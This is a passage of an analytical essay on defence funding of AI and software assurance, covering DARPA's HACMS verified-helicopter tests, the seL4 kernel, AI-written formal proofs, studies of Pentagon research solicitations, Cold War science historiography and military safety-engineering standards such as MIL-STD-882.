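The test of the Little Bird helicopter took place in February 2017 near Mesa, Arizona. This time the attacks came from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick inserted during maintenance. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its course autonomously and safely. DARPA reports two test pilots on board and Klein and colleagues mention one safety pilot, but they agree on the outcome. By then the aircraft also had a verified geofence, a form of run-time assurance that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

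### How far the proofs reach

DARPA says that nobody has yet hacked the system. Like 200 good landings, this is fairly weak evidence on its own, because the next attack or landing may differ from the earlier ones. The result is impressive because of the proofs, which explain why whole classes of untested attack will fail.

The proofs cover less than DARPA's account might suggest. Klein and colleagues, who include the builders of seL4, say that most of the software on the vehicles was not formally verified, and that the argument from the kernel's theorems to the security of the whole aircraft remained informal. The programme assumed that the hardware was correct. It excluded radio jamming and timing channels, in which a program leaks information through how long it takes to do something.

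This design would leave a larger gap on the cargo drone. An attacker who controls the camera partition cannot stop the motors directly, but can still report a false position for the landing pad. Klein and colleagues recognise that a compromised camera could send incorrect data, and the helicopter's mission software checks the data it receives. Such a check would easily catch a pad reported a kilometre away, but would be less likely to catch one reported ten metres away, on somebody's roof. The drone's neural network could make the same mistake without an attacker. HACMS gave strong assurance that intruders could not seize hand-written flight software, which is a different problem from whether a learned component interprets images correctly.

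### After the programme

The quadcopter's code went online under an open-source licence. DARPA reports that it has since applied the tools to satellites and self-driving convoy trucks. In December 2014 it also invited small companies to build components around seL4, which the kernel's co-creator Gernot Heiser (2014) saw as a clear attempt to develop an ecosystem around it. A later DARPA programme, PROVERS, is still paying for that kind of work. Collins Aerospace (2025) describes an initial integration of seL4 into its aircraft mission software under the programme.

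Civilian use has come more slowly. *seL4 in Australia* (Heiser, Klein and Andronick, 2020) lists medical devices, autonomous passenger cars and industrial controls, all still under development at the time. The one product it describes that had passed a security evaluation was a communication device approved for defence use. Anyone could download the quadcopter's secure autopilot, but it had not been widely adopted by 2025, according to *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025).

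The virtuous cycle depends on a military buyer who insists on proofs. Congress did respond to HACMS, but Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, describes a clause in which it told the Pentagon to study such methods, not to require them in contracts. A contractor who can win the work without proofs has much the same reasons to skip them as a pacemaker company. DARPA is plainly willing to pay for proofs, but there is much less evidence that the offices that buy aircraft are.

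Military involvement does not guarantee openness either. General Dynamics, an American defence contractor, owned seL4 until it released the code with the Australian research centre NICTA in July 2014, according to Heiser's blog, microkerneldude. Proprietary ownership had hindered adoption, according to the project's own *History*. DARPA let all the HACMS researchers work on the quadcopter, but only people with ties to Boeing could work on the Little Bird.

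### Who paid for seL4

seL4 itself is an awkward exhibit for the claim that only defence will pay. The project began at NICTA in 2004 and finished its main proof in July 2009, three years before HACMS started. NICTA was a civilian body, which the personal website andygauge describes as a deliberate national investment in computer science. Researchers from the University of New South Wales shared the work. The first planned use was commercial too. NICTA intended to pass the code and proofs to a company called Open Kernel Labs, which sold software to phone makers and mobile networks, according to Comms Business' *Open Kernel Labs and NICTA to deliver verified Microvisor*.

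The other foundation of HACMS was CompCert, a compiler (a program that turns source code into machine code) proven to preserve the code's meaning. Xavier Leroy built it at INRIA, France's public institute for computer science. Fisher and colleagues call the existence of seL4 and CompCert "crucial" to DARPA's decision to fund the programme, because they gave the agency some confidence that it would succeed. Civilian governments thus took the first and most speculative risk. DARPA then paid to build a proven kernel into an aircraft that could survive an attack, which nobody else seems to have been offering to fund.

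If companies underinvest in assurance because the benefits spread to others, then somebody other than a single company should pay, or the law should change companies' incentives. Neither conclusion requires the money to come from a defence ministry. A civilian research council could fund the same proofs, and a regulator could require them, as aviation authorities already require expensive evidence for flight software. Supporters of defence funding therefore also need to argue that civilian institutions will not in practice do these things for long enough.

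The history of the seL4 group lends this some support. NICTA became part of Data61, a unit of Australia's national science agency, in 2015. In July 2021 the group, Trustworthy Systems, complained that Data61 had cut it down from more than 50 people two years earlier, although it brought in millions of dollars a year from DARPA, companies and others. iTnews reported in *UNSW gives dumped Data61 seL4 research group funding lifeline* that Data61's parent agency was shifting its attention to new goals, including artificial intelligence. Civilian support proved unreliable, but DARPA's money had not protected the group either, and a civilian university, UNSW, rescued it by taking it back.

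Klein and colleagues write that engineers can now build seL4-based systems for less than the cost of traditional testing. If so, expense no longer explains why companies hold back. The researchers have an interest in saying this, but their claim fits the economics of the 40 manufacturers. The first copy of a verified kernel costs millions, and later users can build on it without paying for the proof again. Public money, whoever provides it, is most useful for that first copy.

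### Proofs written by AI

Companies have long paid for weaker guarantees. Fisher and colleagues describe INFER, a Facebook tool that checks each proposed change to the company's phone apps in under ten minutes. It is this fast because it looks only for a couple of common faults. Companies neglected more expensive assurance, such as proofs like seL4's, which take years of expert labour.

That labour has become far cheaper. A language model can write a proof, submit it to a small program called a proof checker, and try again if the checker rejects it. Even frequent mistakes matter little, because the checker should reject any faulty proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that this would transform the economics of verification, and that demand would also rise because people would want proofs about AI-written code.

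Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that the company's Claude models, in a collaboration with the firm Theorem, had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a few weeks. Engineers already test these libraries by feeding random data to small programs that call them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reported that, for 239 such programs, Claude proved that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check.

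These theorems are narrower than seL4's. A library that never crashes may still give wrong answers, whereas the seL4 proof shows that the kernel does everything its specification says. The proofs also assume a simple type of processor, RISC-V, and programs that do one thing at a time, while most people run the libraries on other chips. Two security firms, Zellic and V12, are working on proofs for the more common x86 processors. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026), published about six weeks after the project began, presents a proof about a complete program, from launch to exit. The proof holds for one processor and assumes that nothing outside interferes with the program.

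The x86 work bears directly on the first premise. Companies will sometimes pay for a public good when it helps them sell something else. In 2017 Fisher and colleagues listed a mathematical model of the x86 instruction set among the problems still to solve, and noted that such models take a lot of labour to build but can benefit many applications. Zellic and V12 have built a version and published a preview of it, and Anthropic is publishing some of its proofs, although this is the kind of work that companies are supposed to leave to governments. Their motives are probably commercial, since Anthropic sells the AI model that writes the proofs and Zellic sells security reviews.

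None of this shows that the market would have produced the seL4 proof in 2009 or flown the Little Bird in 2017. Anthropic's proofs also draw on earlier public research, because Claude wrote them for Rocq (formerly Coq), the proof assistant Leroy used to verify CompCert. The market-failure argument holds up reasonably well as a claim about the past, provided that civilian governments are credited alongside DARPA, but it is now a weak reason for defence to keep paying for general proofs about ordinary software.

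### What is left for defence

As proofs become easier to produce, deciding what to prove becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their employer sells help with these, but the point is sound. Anthropic could easily draw specifications from the existing tests, and everyone agrees that a library should not crash. Nobody has an equivalent source for what a drone should do when its satellite signal, radio link and view of the ground all become suspect at once. A parcel company would have little reason to work this out for cases where an enemy causes all three problems on purpose.

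Other work needs things that only armed forces and their suppliers have, such as classified knowledge of enemy jamming, or the software of a military helicopter and permission to attack it in flight. This work is the best candidate for assurance that nobody else will fund, but it is also the least likely to produce results that civilians can use, because much of its value lies in details that a ministry will want to keep secret. The argument's premises therefore conflict, since the case that defence must pay gets stronger as a problem becomes more specific to war, while the work becomes less likely to produce tools for everyone.

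DARPA seems not to have responded publicly to the AI-written proofs, but its description of Assured Autonomy suggests part of a response. Autonomous systems in unpredictable surroundings increasingly rely on machine learning, which in DARPA's words lacks "the necessary mathematical framework to provide guarantees on correctness". The proofs from Anthropic and Zellic concern conventional programs, so they don't address this problem. DARPA chose military vehicles as test problems but expected the tools to be relevant to other machines with learned components.

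This is a good but incomplete reply. Civilian demand for such tools exists, since anyone who builds a driverless car also needs assurance about learned components. That demand makes civilian use of the tools more plausible, but it also weakens the claim that only defence could sponsor them. DARPA now shares some of the work with civilian agencies, as in AI Forge.

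## The case that military sponsorship steers research towards war

Critics of military sponsorship care more about what researchers do to win the money than about who else would pay. A university department that needs grants hires people who can get them. Those people learn to describe their ideas in terms that a defence ministry likes. After some years, without anybody having ordered it, the field has become good at the problems armed forces have.

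Widder, Gururaja and Suchman give the fullest version of this argument as it applies to AI in *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024). They call the process "mutual enlistment" because the Pentagon recruits academics to work on its problems, while the academics' promises influence what it asks for. Their evidence is the text of the Pentagon's research solicitations.

### How the study worked

The researchers started with 46,175 solicitations from Grants.gov, the American government's website for grant calls. Of these, 9,292 came from the Department of Defense. They kept only the PDFs, since the other files were mostly budget sheets, templates and instructions. This left 7,187 documents issued between late 2007 and late 2023.

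There were too many calls to read closely, so they used software to find the ones worth reading. A search engine let them search keywords by date and agency. A clustering program grouped titles that differed by only a few characters, which brought together successive years of the same funding programme. A topic model, which sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together, divided the text into 40 themes.

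Widder and colleagues concentrated their close reading on three recurring programmes that the Pentagon classes as basic research. The Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI) mostly funds science and engineering, the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship supports individual professors, and the Minerva Research Initiative pays for social science. The researchers also read a selection of the 101 DARPA documents that came up in a search for "AI".

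### Basic research with a military purpose

In its 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush fellowship, the Pentagon invites "blue sky" research with no particular product in mind, but requires the work to be "related to long-term national security needs". The aims it lists include new military capabilities and students trained for the defence workforce. In a call to historically Black colleges, the Army suggests that research on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could help target artillery. Another call, on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", classes the core work as basic research but offers a path to applied funding.

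Widder and colleagues conclude that applicants improve their chances by showing military relevance. They infer this from the wording, without seeing reviewers' scores, and some of that wording is boilerplate. The phrase about national security needs, for example, belongs to the Pentagon's standard definition of basic research, so it appears whether or not reviewers give it any weight. Congress shares the responsibility. Hashimoto (1998) recounts in *Science after 1940* that the Mansfield Amendment of the early 1970s barred the Pentagon from funding basic research without a "direct or apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". Congress soon relaxed that test, but a defence agency still has to explain why a project falls within its remit.

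Still, the inference is fair, because in its later call for AIQ proposals DARPA made contribution to national security the second criterion, after scientific quality.

The study's moral claim is that the label "basic" gives researchers "moral wiggle room" by letting them regard their work as unconnected to killing. In a survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, AI professionals were more willing to work on Pentagon-funded projects if the money was solely for basic research. This offers the claim some support, and the label seems to help with recruitment, but only about 4% of those approached replied, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021).

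### "One small problem"

Widder and colleagues noticed that funding agencies often praise a method, admit that it has a limitation, and then offer money to fix it. They call this the "one small problem" caveat. A 2011 MURI call, for example, said that game theory describes how "emotionless geniuses" behave, when the military has to deal with ordinary people. A 2021 call praised the "dramatic success" of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, at games such as chess and Go, but expressed doubt that it would work on practical problems. Writing in this way lets an agency defend its past spending while asking for more money, and direct the new work towards military conditions.

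Over the years the problems became narrower and more often concerned machine learning. The 2011 call on game theory let applicants largely decide how to model deception. A 2024 call was entirely about generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks in which one produces fakes and the other is trained to detect them. In the Minerva programme, "belief formation" became "belief propagation", which is the name of an algorithm.

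The neuroscience section of the Vannevar Bush call changed most. In 2016 its topics included brain-machine interfaces to help people recover from traumatic brain injuries, and soldiers' resilience to sleep loss. Later versions covered interfaces to connect soldiers with AI systems, and brain research to inspire new AI. This is the study's best evidence of steering, because a military AI aim replaced a medical one within a continuing programme.

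It is less clear who was steering the research. Widder and colleagues point out that techniques appeared in the calls after they had become prominent in universities. Researchers invented generative adversarial networks in 2014, for example, so a call devoted to them in 2024 was following academic fashion ten years late. Widder and colleagues themselves use the word "mutual", and a sponsor that takes its ideas from a field cannot be the only one setting the field's direction.

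### From "crippling fragility" to inevitability

The study also found that the Pentagon changed how it described deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In calls from 2017 and 2018, officials complained of its "crippling fragility" and suggested that its need for data ruled it out for controlling military systems. Several calls barred applicants from proposing it.

By 2020 the tone was different. A MURI call on machine learning cited the "success of autonomous cars on US roads", although Widder and colleagues point out that those cars had not got beyond trials in narrowly defined areas. The same call said that tiny changes in operating conditions could easily defeat deep learning. A year later, another call predicted, without giving evidence, that autonomous systems would carry out many cyber tasks within ten years. It also said that deep learning offers few guarantees about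 behaviour. The officials who wrote these calls knew about the weaknesses but no longer treated them as a reason to wait.

The shift in these documents is real, but Widder and colleagues overstate it when they write that the military considered deep learning "wholly unsuitable" until about 2020. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017 to analyse drone video with deep learning, and DARPA began Assured Autonomy, its programme on learning-enabled components, the same year, so different offices evidently held different views. Some of the later confidence has also proved justified. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and AI does a good deal of cyber work. Neither success shows that a neural network will withstand deliberate attempts to fool it, which was the problem the officials had admitted.

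### When the weakness is the subject

Widder and colleagues come closest to discussing assurance when they examine a May 2022 DARPA call, *Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning*. The programme seeks trustworthy autonomous systems. DARPA says that "high levels of autonomy remain elusive" and calls trust the key to the Pentagon's success in adopting autonomy. It expects benefits including faster missions, less mental strain on troops and more distance between them and danger. The researchers see such work as helping to legitimise the further automation of weapons.

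They do not extend the "one small problem" pattern to testing research in general. Doing so is an inference, but a natural one, because a tester's job is to study weaknesses.

Suppose a team finds that the cargo drone misses its landing pad in one out of fifty snowy landings. The drone's owner could scrap it, keep it out of the snow, or pay for research on snow. A research agency that wants the military to adopt drones will usually prefer to fund the research, and its next call for proposals will describe a promising machine that still has trouble in winter. If agencies always respond this way, they will never treat repeated failures as a reason not to use the drone. A researcher who suspects that nobody can make the drone safe enough for its purpose will struggle to find a call for research on that question.

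AIQ fits this description fairly well. DARPA took Shafto's complaint about unpredictable AI systems as a reason to fund better prediction, though it could also be a reason to keep those systems away from weapons for now.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this inference, however. An operational tester with no stake in a research programme can use its tools to fail a weapon as well as to clear it. The calls that ruled out deep learning also show that military sponsors sometimes respond to a technology's weakness by avoiding it.

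Besides, most research funders write like this. A medical charity might announce that a drug works well except in patients who develop resistance, and then offer grants for work on resistance. The pattern would be evidence about defence in particular only if military agencies responded differently from civilian agencies facing the same weakness.

### What solicitations can and cannot show

Nobody seems to have made that comparison, although the data exist. Dan Bateyko, who collected the solicitations for Widder and colleagues, also used his Grants.gov collection to study civilian agencies. *One Bad NOFO?* (Bateyko and Levy, 2025) examined 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024, leaving out defence and intelligence agencies. It found 407 funding opportunities that paid for AI or encouraged grant winners to use it. Only nine grant programmes had criteria or restrictions specific to AI.

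This makes the Pentagon look less unusual, since civilian agencies also promote AI and attach few conditions. But Bateyko and Levy did not check whether those agencies use the "one small problem" argument. Their study does support reading the calls themselves, because the notices revealed AI funding that summaries and spending records missed. No later study appears to have applied their method to defence.

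Widder and colleagues did not examine who received the funding or how they used it, and they say that a study of contracts would deepen their work. A mathematician might mention artillery in her proposal and then prove the theorem she would have proved anyway. If this happens often, the funding calls make the Pentagon's influence on research look greater than it is.

The researchers also say they did not attempt a quantitative analysis, and they call their findings "indicative". They do not say how many calls contain the caveat. They chose the DARPA calls in the battlefield section because those calls explicitly anticipated battlefield use, so the examples cannot show how common such calls are. The study establishes that the Pentagon has repeatedly asked for research in these terms, but not how far the research changed as a result.

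### Forman, Kevles and the physics that might have been

Historians have argued over the same question about Cold War physics for nearly forty years, and they have better records to work from. The dispute began with a long 1987 article by the historian Paul Forman. Kaiser (2020) went through Forman's figures in a lecture at MIT. Funding for basic physics in the United States grew 25-fold in about 15 years, starting just before the Second World War. Defence-related agencies supplied 96% of the money for academic research in 1949. By 1954 their share was 98%, even though Congress had created the National Science Foundation, a civilian funder, in 1950. These shares include the Atomic Energy Commission, which was nominally civilian but ran the nuclear weapons complex.

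Forman argued that military funding changed both what physicists studied and how they studied it. In his view, they came to value technical feats and devices over understanding nature, while enjoying what he called "the illusion of autonomy" (quoted in Wang, *The politics of big science in the Cold War*, 1995). According to Hashimoto, Forman drew on a comparison of atomic physics in America and Europe, and attributed the Americans' more pragmatic, instrument-centred style to their work on weapons.

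Daniel Kevles, in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990), replied that physics had flourished under military patronage. Particle physics grew along with fields that had direct military uses, such as microelectronics, and physics became more diverse. In Wang's summary, Kevles held that most physicists welcomed the change. Kevles also doubted that there was ever a "true" physics for military money to distort. He accepted that some physicists pursue questions that arise within physics itself, but pointed out that fluid mechanics has long taken its problems from ships, aircraft and missiles.

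This is a good objection to the word "distorted", which implies that research has a proper shape, but a weaker one to the claim that military money steers research. Supporting that claim only requires estimating what the same people would have done with different money, even if that work would have been no purer.

Historians also disagree about that estimate. Roger Geiger argues that university research would have been far smaller without defence support, and that this would have been a greater distortion. Hashimoto finds him more persuasive than Kevles. Stuart Leslie measures the harm by the opportunities lost, though nobody can know exactly what those were.

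Later work suggests that both sides were partly right. *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, the fields most often cited as evidence of distortion. It finds that the physicists who built military devices were also working on fundamental problems. On the other side, Physics Today's *Cold War science* describes Benjamin Wilson's argument that the hope of shooting down missiles with lasers gave rise to the field of nonlinear optics. Both can be true, since a military problem can create a field in which people then do excellent fundamental work.

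Forman's argument could be tested in AI assurance by comparing researchers with similar training but different sponsors. The comparison would support him if groups with defence money kept working on cunning enemies and jammed radios while similar groups with civilian money worked on worn sensors and careless pedestrians. The support would be stronger if groups changed subject soon after winning a defence grant.

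Someone who followed Kevles would ask whether the range of questions had grown and whether researchers still controlled their own programme. Kevles's view would be stronger if academics had suggested the topics in the calls and had kept publishing about civilian machines. Military phrases in a solicitation would matter little. On this reading, the rewritten neuroscience topic supports Forman, while the late arrival of generative adversarial networks supports Kevles.

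The physicists Forman studied also had almost no other source of funding. Companies and civilian agencies fund AI research heavily, so defence agencies have no such monopoly over it, although a few universities still depend on the Pentagon for much of their research income. Researchers are more likely to depend almost entirely on defence money in small areas, such as the testing of armed drones, than across the whole field.

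### The projects a sponsor refused

Rejected proposals are better evidence than either calls for proposals or national comparisons, because they record what particular scientists wanted to do. *Science on a Mission* (Oreskes, 2020) uses such records to study the US Navy's sponsorship of oceanography. *L'océan sous surveillance* (Jouvenet, 2022) recounts one of Oreskes's cases, in which the Navy refused a 1965 proposal to search for the giant squid with Alvin, a research submarine built for the Navy. Forty years later, a Japanese team made headlines with the first observation of a live giant squid in its natural habitat.

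Oreskes also found more serious losses. American oceanographers could have made climate change a central subject at any time from the 1950s to the 1970s, and some wanted to, but they made little progress under the Navy's agenda. The Navy also kept maps of the sea floor secret, which in her view delayed the theory of plate tectonics, because the geologists best able to interpret the maps could not see them. Some oceanographers got round the secrecy rules by publishing blurred versions of the maps.

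The same patronage also led to great discoveries. Scientists on Alvin found hot springs on the ocean floor, surrounded by previously unknown forms of life. Jouvenet finds Oreskes's analysis convincing but notes that she concentrated on a few institutions. Her method largely answers Kevles's objection, because readers can see that the sponsor refused researchers' requests to study something without having to imagine an ideal oceanography.

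The nearest equivalent for assurance research would be the abstracts that DARPA rejected for programmes such as AIQ. The case for steering would be much stronger if many of them proposed to study rare failures or harm to bystanders. DARPA has not published them, and researchers rarely disclose their rejections.

### Researchers who take the money

Some academics defend taking military money by arguing that the research serves a good purpose. In *Why I took military funding*, Bryson (2016) says she accepted it for research on cultural variation and on agent-based modelling, which simulates many interacting individuals. She argues that the American military made mistakes in Afghanistan and Iraq between 2001 and 2004 that cost many lives, and that planners who understood cultural differences better might have avoided some of them. A tester of autonomous weapons could similarly argue that a well-tested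 weapon will hit fewer bystanders. This argument accepts that sponsors influence what is studied, but holds that the influence can be good. Its critics worry about the longer term. The Ford School of Public Policy's *Ethical implications of defense funding in social science* sets out Joy Rohde's argument that military money led the social sciences of global affairs to "militarize".

Others point to the generality of their results. In the discussion under *The Lie of "It's Just Math"* (2020), a mathematician at the University of California, Riverside, describes a subcontract from a DARPA programme on designing complex systems. It supported two of his students and led to new pure mathematics, including what he calls network models. Leinster's post summarises an article by Jade Master, also at Riverside, urging mathematicians to refuse such money. Master argues that no mathematics is too abstract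 for military use and that the Pentagon wants access to the mathematical community as well as the theorems.

Noam Chomsky's claim that the military "didn't care" what researchers did is a poor description of AIQ, where DARPA set the metrics before choosing the teams. It may be true of parts of the university he joined in the 1950s. Chomsky, though a severe critic of American foreign policy, made the claim in an interview quoted in Science and Revolution's *Department of Defense R&D in the University*, where he also said that the Pentagon was a funnel through which taxpayers paid for the high-tech economy.

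Widder and colleagues argue that an open, abstract result does not end a researcher's responsibility, because the same sponsor links basic work to applied work and is also buying relationships. The Vannevar Bush call supports the claim about relationships, since it lists long-term ties between academics and the Pentagon among its objectives. Widder and colleagues do not accuse funded researchers of wanting to cause harm, and say that attributing intent is not their main aim, but they conclude that academics who take the money must face up to their part in American military power. One of them, Sireesh Gururaja, acknowledges military funding for some of his own work, though not for this project. That makes it harder to dismiss the paper as the view of people who can afford to refuse it, but it also shows that military money did not stop him from criticising the military.

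Sincere accounts from researchers cannot settle how much a sponsor influenced them. *Science on a Mission* (2023), Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of Oreskes's book, describes a popular story that oceanographers "painted their projects blue", pretending that pure science was relevant to the Navy in order to get it funded. Oreskes found that they had instead "painted their projects white", later playing down how much the Navy's interests had shaped their work. Some were deceiving themselves, and some shared the Navy's anti-communism so fully that they took its priorities for granted. The Riverside mathematician may be right about his subcontract, but his account alone is not enough to show it.

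*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) responds to this criticism by proposing that universities refuse DARPA money, set up committees to review it before accepting, or restrict what they publish and which technology they transfer for use in weapons. The paper asserts that these "veto points" existed in past decisions but presents no data on whether using them would have changed anything. Restricting publication could easily backfire, since the military sponsor would normally still receive the results while civilian engineers lost them. A review committee is a better idea. Before the university accepts a grant for testing research, the committee could ask whether the sponsor would consider it a success to find that a system is unfit for its purpose.

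## The case for defending established safety engineering

Widder and colleagues worry about what military money does to researchers, while Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, are concerned with AI companies' effect on the military. Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer, and both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of the technology industry. They argue that defence and nuclear engineers built demanding methods for judging whether a machine is safe enough, tied to levels of risk that society had agreed to accept. AI companies now offer general tests of what a model can do and loosely defined red teaming, and the Pentagon accepts these because it fears falling behind China. Military practice can set a precedent for civilian safety, so energy companies and police forces may adopt the weaker tests too.

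This makes them unusual among critics of military AI, since they want the armed forces to hold on to their own rules.

### Who decides how much risk to accept

Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and then on civilian nuclear power, was a pioneer of probabilistic risk analysis. Following him, Khlaaf and Myers West define risk tolerance as how much risk a society or person will accept. A risk threshold expresses this tolerance as a level above which somebody must act and below which they may accept the risk.

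For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people, roughly the risk of everyday life, and a design target at least a thousand times lower. (The paper gives the target both as 10⁻⁸ deaths per person per year and as 0.1 deaths per million people, which is ten times higher.)

Starr also noted that people add up harm in different ways. If only the total matters, disabling one person for a year is as bad as disabling 365 people for a day each. If each further day harms the same person more than the last, the first case is much worse. He thought that democracies mix the two ways of counting, while autocracies and military organisations tend to count only the total. He believed that in a democracy, experts should only measure the risk, and someone with public authority should decide whether to take it.

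### From a hazard to a number

Engineers then carry out hazard analysis, which means looking for ways the machine could cause harm. In a hazard and operability study, a team reviews the design using prompts such as "none", "more" and "late", and works out what would happen if, for example, the cargo drone's height reading arrived late. Failure modes and effects analysis takes each part and traces what happens when it breaks. Fault tree analysis starts from an accident and works backwards to its possible causes.

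Suppose the drone can land on a person only if its neural network picks an occupied spot and a separate heat sensor then fails to stop the descent. If the two failures are independent, the analyst can multiply their probabilities, but she has no trustworthy figure for the network. Conference slides from NDIA, the American defence industry's association, describe a conservative approach that sets the probability of software failure to 1. The analyst then assumes that the network always picks an occupied spot and relies entirely on the heat sensor for safety.

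The sensor is a protection system, and safety integrity levels (SILs) grade such systems by how often they fail when needed. Suppose it fails on 0.5% of demands, and the drone starts to descend on somebody ten times a year. The expected number of dangerous events is

10 × 0.005 = 0.05 a year

or one every 20 years on average. The sensor has cut the danger by a factor of 200, which puts it in SIL 2. The last column below shows what each level would mean for this drone.

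| Level | Failures per demand | Risk reduction factor | Average time between dangerous events, at ten demands a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 | 1 to 10 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 | 10 to 100 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 | 100 to 1,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1,000 to 10,000 years |

In practice, the engineer does this calculation in reverse. If a regulator will tolerate one such event every 500 years, or 0.002 a year, the sensor may fail on at most 0.002 ÷ 10 = 0.02% of demands. The engineer therefore needs SIL 3. By the formula for test landings, demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 15,000 trials without a failure.

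At an average of one dangerous event every 20 years, a single drone has about a 63% chance of at least one in its first 20 years, and a fleet of 200 would average ten a year. IEC 61508, the international standard behind these levels, uses the percentages only for systems needed at most once a year. For systems needed more often, it uses dangerous failures per hour. The label "SIL 2" is therefore imprecise here, though the arithmetic is still correct.

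### The military standard

Khlaaf and Myers West treat the Pentagon's own standard, MIL-STD-882, as a model of established practice. Under *MIL-STD-882E*, engineers list each hazard, judge how bad the resulting accident could be and how likely it is, and look up the risk in a matrix. They rate any accident that could kill someone as catastrophic.

| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
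|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Engineers first try to design a hazard out, then to reduce it, and an official must accept any remaining risk in writing. The higher the risk, the more senior that official must be. "Occasional" means likely to happen at some time in an item's life, while "Remote" means unlikely but possible, so the choice between these two likelihood ratings can determine who must accept a risk of death.

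LDRA, a company that sells software testing tools, quotes the standard as ruling out estimates of software reliability "in the same manner as hardware". Engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with the software's degree of control, ranging from "autonomous" to no involvement in safety. The most critical software needs analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code, as well as in-depth safety testing. If any of that work is missing, the programme manager must prepare a formal assessment so that somebody can accept a HIGH risk, according to a second set of slides from NDIA.

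The landing network would belong at the top level if nothing else could stop the descent. But an analyst could learn little from its code or requirements, so a manager could not honestly call the work complete, and someone senior would have to sign to accept a HIGH risk. This is a safeguard because it puts a named person on record as accepting a gap that a good benchmark score might hide, though it does not stop anyone from flying the drone.

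### "Safety case" and "red team"

Khlaaf and Myers West first object to how AI companies use the word "safety". In AI it often refers to alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its makers intended, or to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a weapon. Safety engineers are more concerned with the harm a system causes in a particular setting while carrying out its task. A model could do well on alignment tests and still mistake a roof for a landing pad.

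Defenders of established safety engineering think the change in what "safety" means has political drawbacks. Safety engineering is a large part of what makes power plants reliable, yet in February 2025 Vice President JD Vance dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" while saying that reliable power plants would help win the AI future.

Traditionally, a team sets a threshold and then writes a safety case to show that its system meets it. Google DeepMind's framework for its most advanced models instead described a target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and Myers West object that this reverses the process, because the safety case helps to define the target it should show the system has met. They also criticise claims that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" when nobody has specified how large or how improbable the catastrophe must be.

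Some AI researchers have avoided the traditional form of safety argument because a team that sets out to argue for safety may overlook evidence against it. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that engineers already deal with this through "defeaters", which are recorded reasons for doubt that the team must answer.

They are less convincing on red teams. They write that a red team in cybersecurity stages an attack to see whether an organisation can detect it and respond, whereas in AI the term has come to mean prompting a model for harmful answers and then training it to refuse. The HACMS attackers fit neither description. Their work was informative because it tested a claim the engineers had made in advance, that nobody could escape from the camera partition. A week of prompting a chatbot provides much weaker evidence if nobody has stated a claim that the results could refute. This seems a better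 objection than the one about definitions.

Their examples from Gaza show what can happen without such analysis. Citing press reports, they describe an Israeli algorithm that estimated the number of civilians in an area from mobile phone data, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. A failure modes worksheet would probably have listed a switched-off phone among its first entries. They also describe Israeli forces using general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted calls despite the models' weak Arabic, and warn that errors accumulate as one system feeds another. If three successive steps are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time. These cases support the older methods, but they do not show that companies' evaluations had displaced those methods.

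### Task Force Lima

Khlaaf and Myers West's main evidence about the Pentagon is Task Force Lima, which they say the department created to develop a way to evaluate general-purpose models for defence. In their account, the task force chose "capabilities evaluation" over traditional safety practice. It was then replaced by an AI Rapid Capabilities Cell built for quick experiments, with few details about how anyone would test the systems.

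The *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024), from the Pentagon's chief AI office (CDAO), supports only part of this. The deputy secretary of defense set up the task force in August 2023, and the first of its five objectives was to accelerate promising generative AI projects. The objectives also included evaluation, but of training, personnel, facilities and policy as well as technology. The summary does not use the phrase "capabilities evaluation" or mention hazard analysis or any level of acceptable risk.

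The task force did recognise the problem, naming "limited test and evaluation techniques" among the technical issues that constrain deployment. It recommended putting test teams inside pilot projects and told leaders to use generative AI only where it is well suited. It also advised the Pentagon to rely on commercial products and save its own research money for military tasks that those products cannot handle. This advice is probably the document's best support for the claim that influence runs from companies to defence.

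In Nextgov's *DOD's generative AI task force looks for 'blind spots'* (2024), the task force's mission commander said that using the technology was "the only way that we're going to learn the limits". That is reasonable for summarising email, one of the uses under study, but it would be a terrible way to learn the limits of a model that helps to choose targets. The severity categories in MIL-STD-882 exist to separate such cases, and the task force had done some of the groundwork for applying them. The head of DOD's AI office told DefenseScoop that in 12 months it had sorted hundreds of tasks into 15 areas, from command and control to financial management. Someone could then have recorded the worst credible accident in each area.

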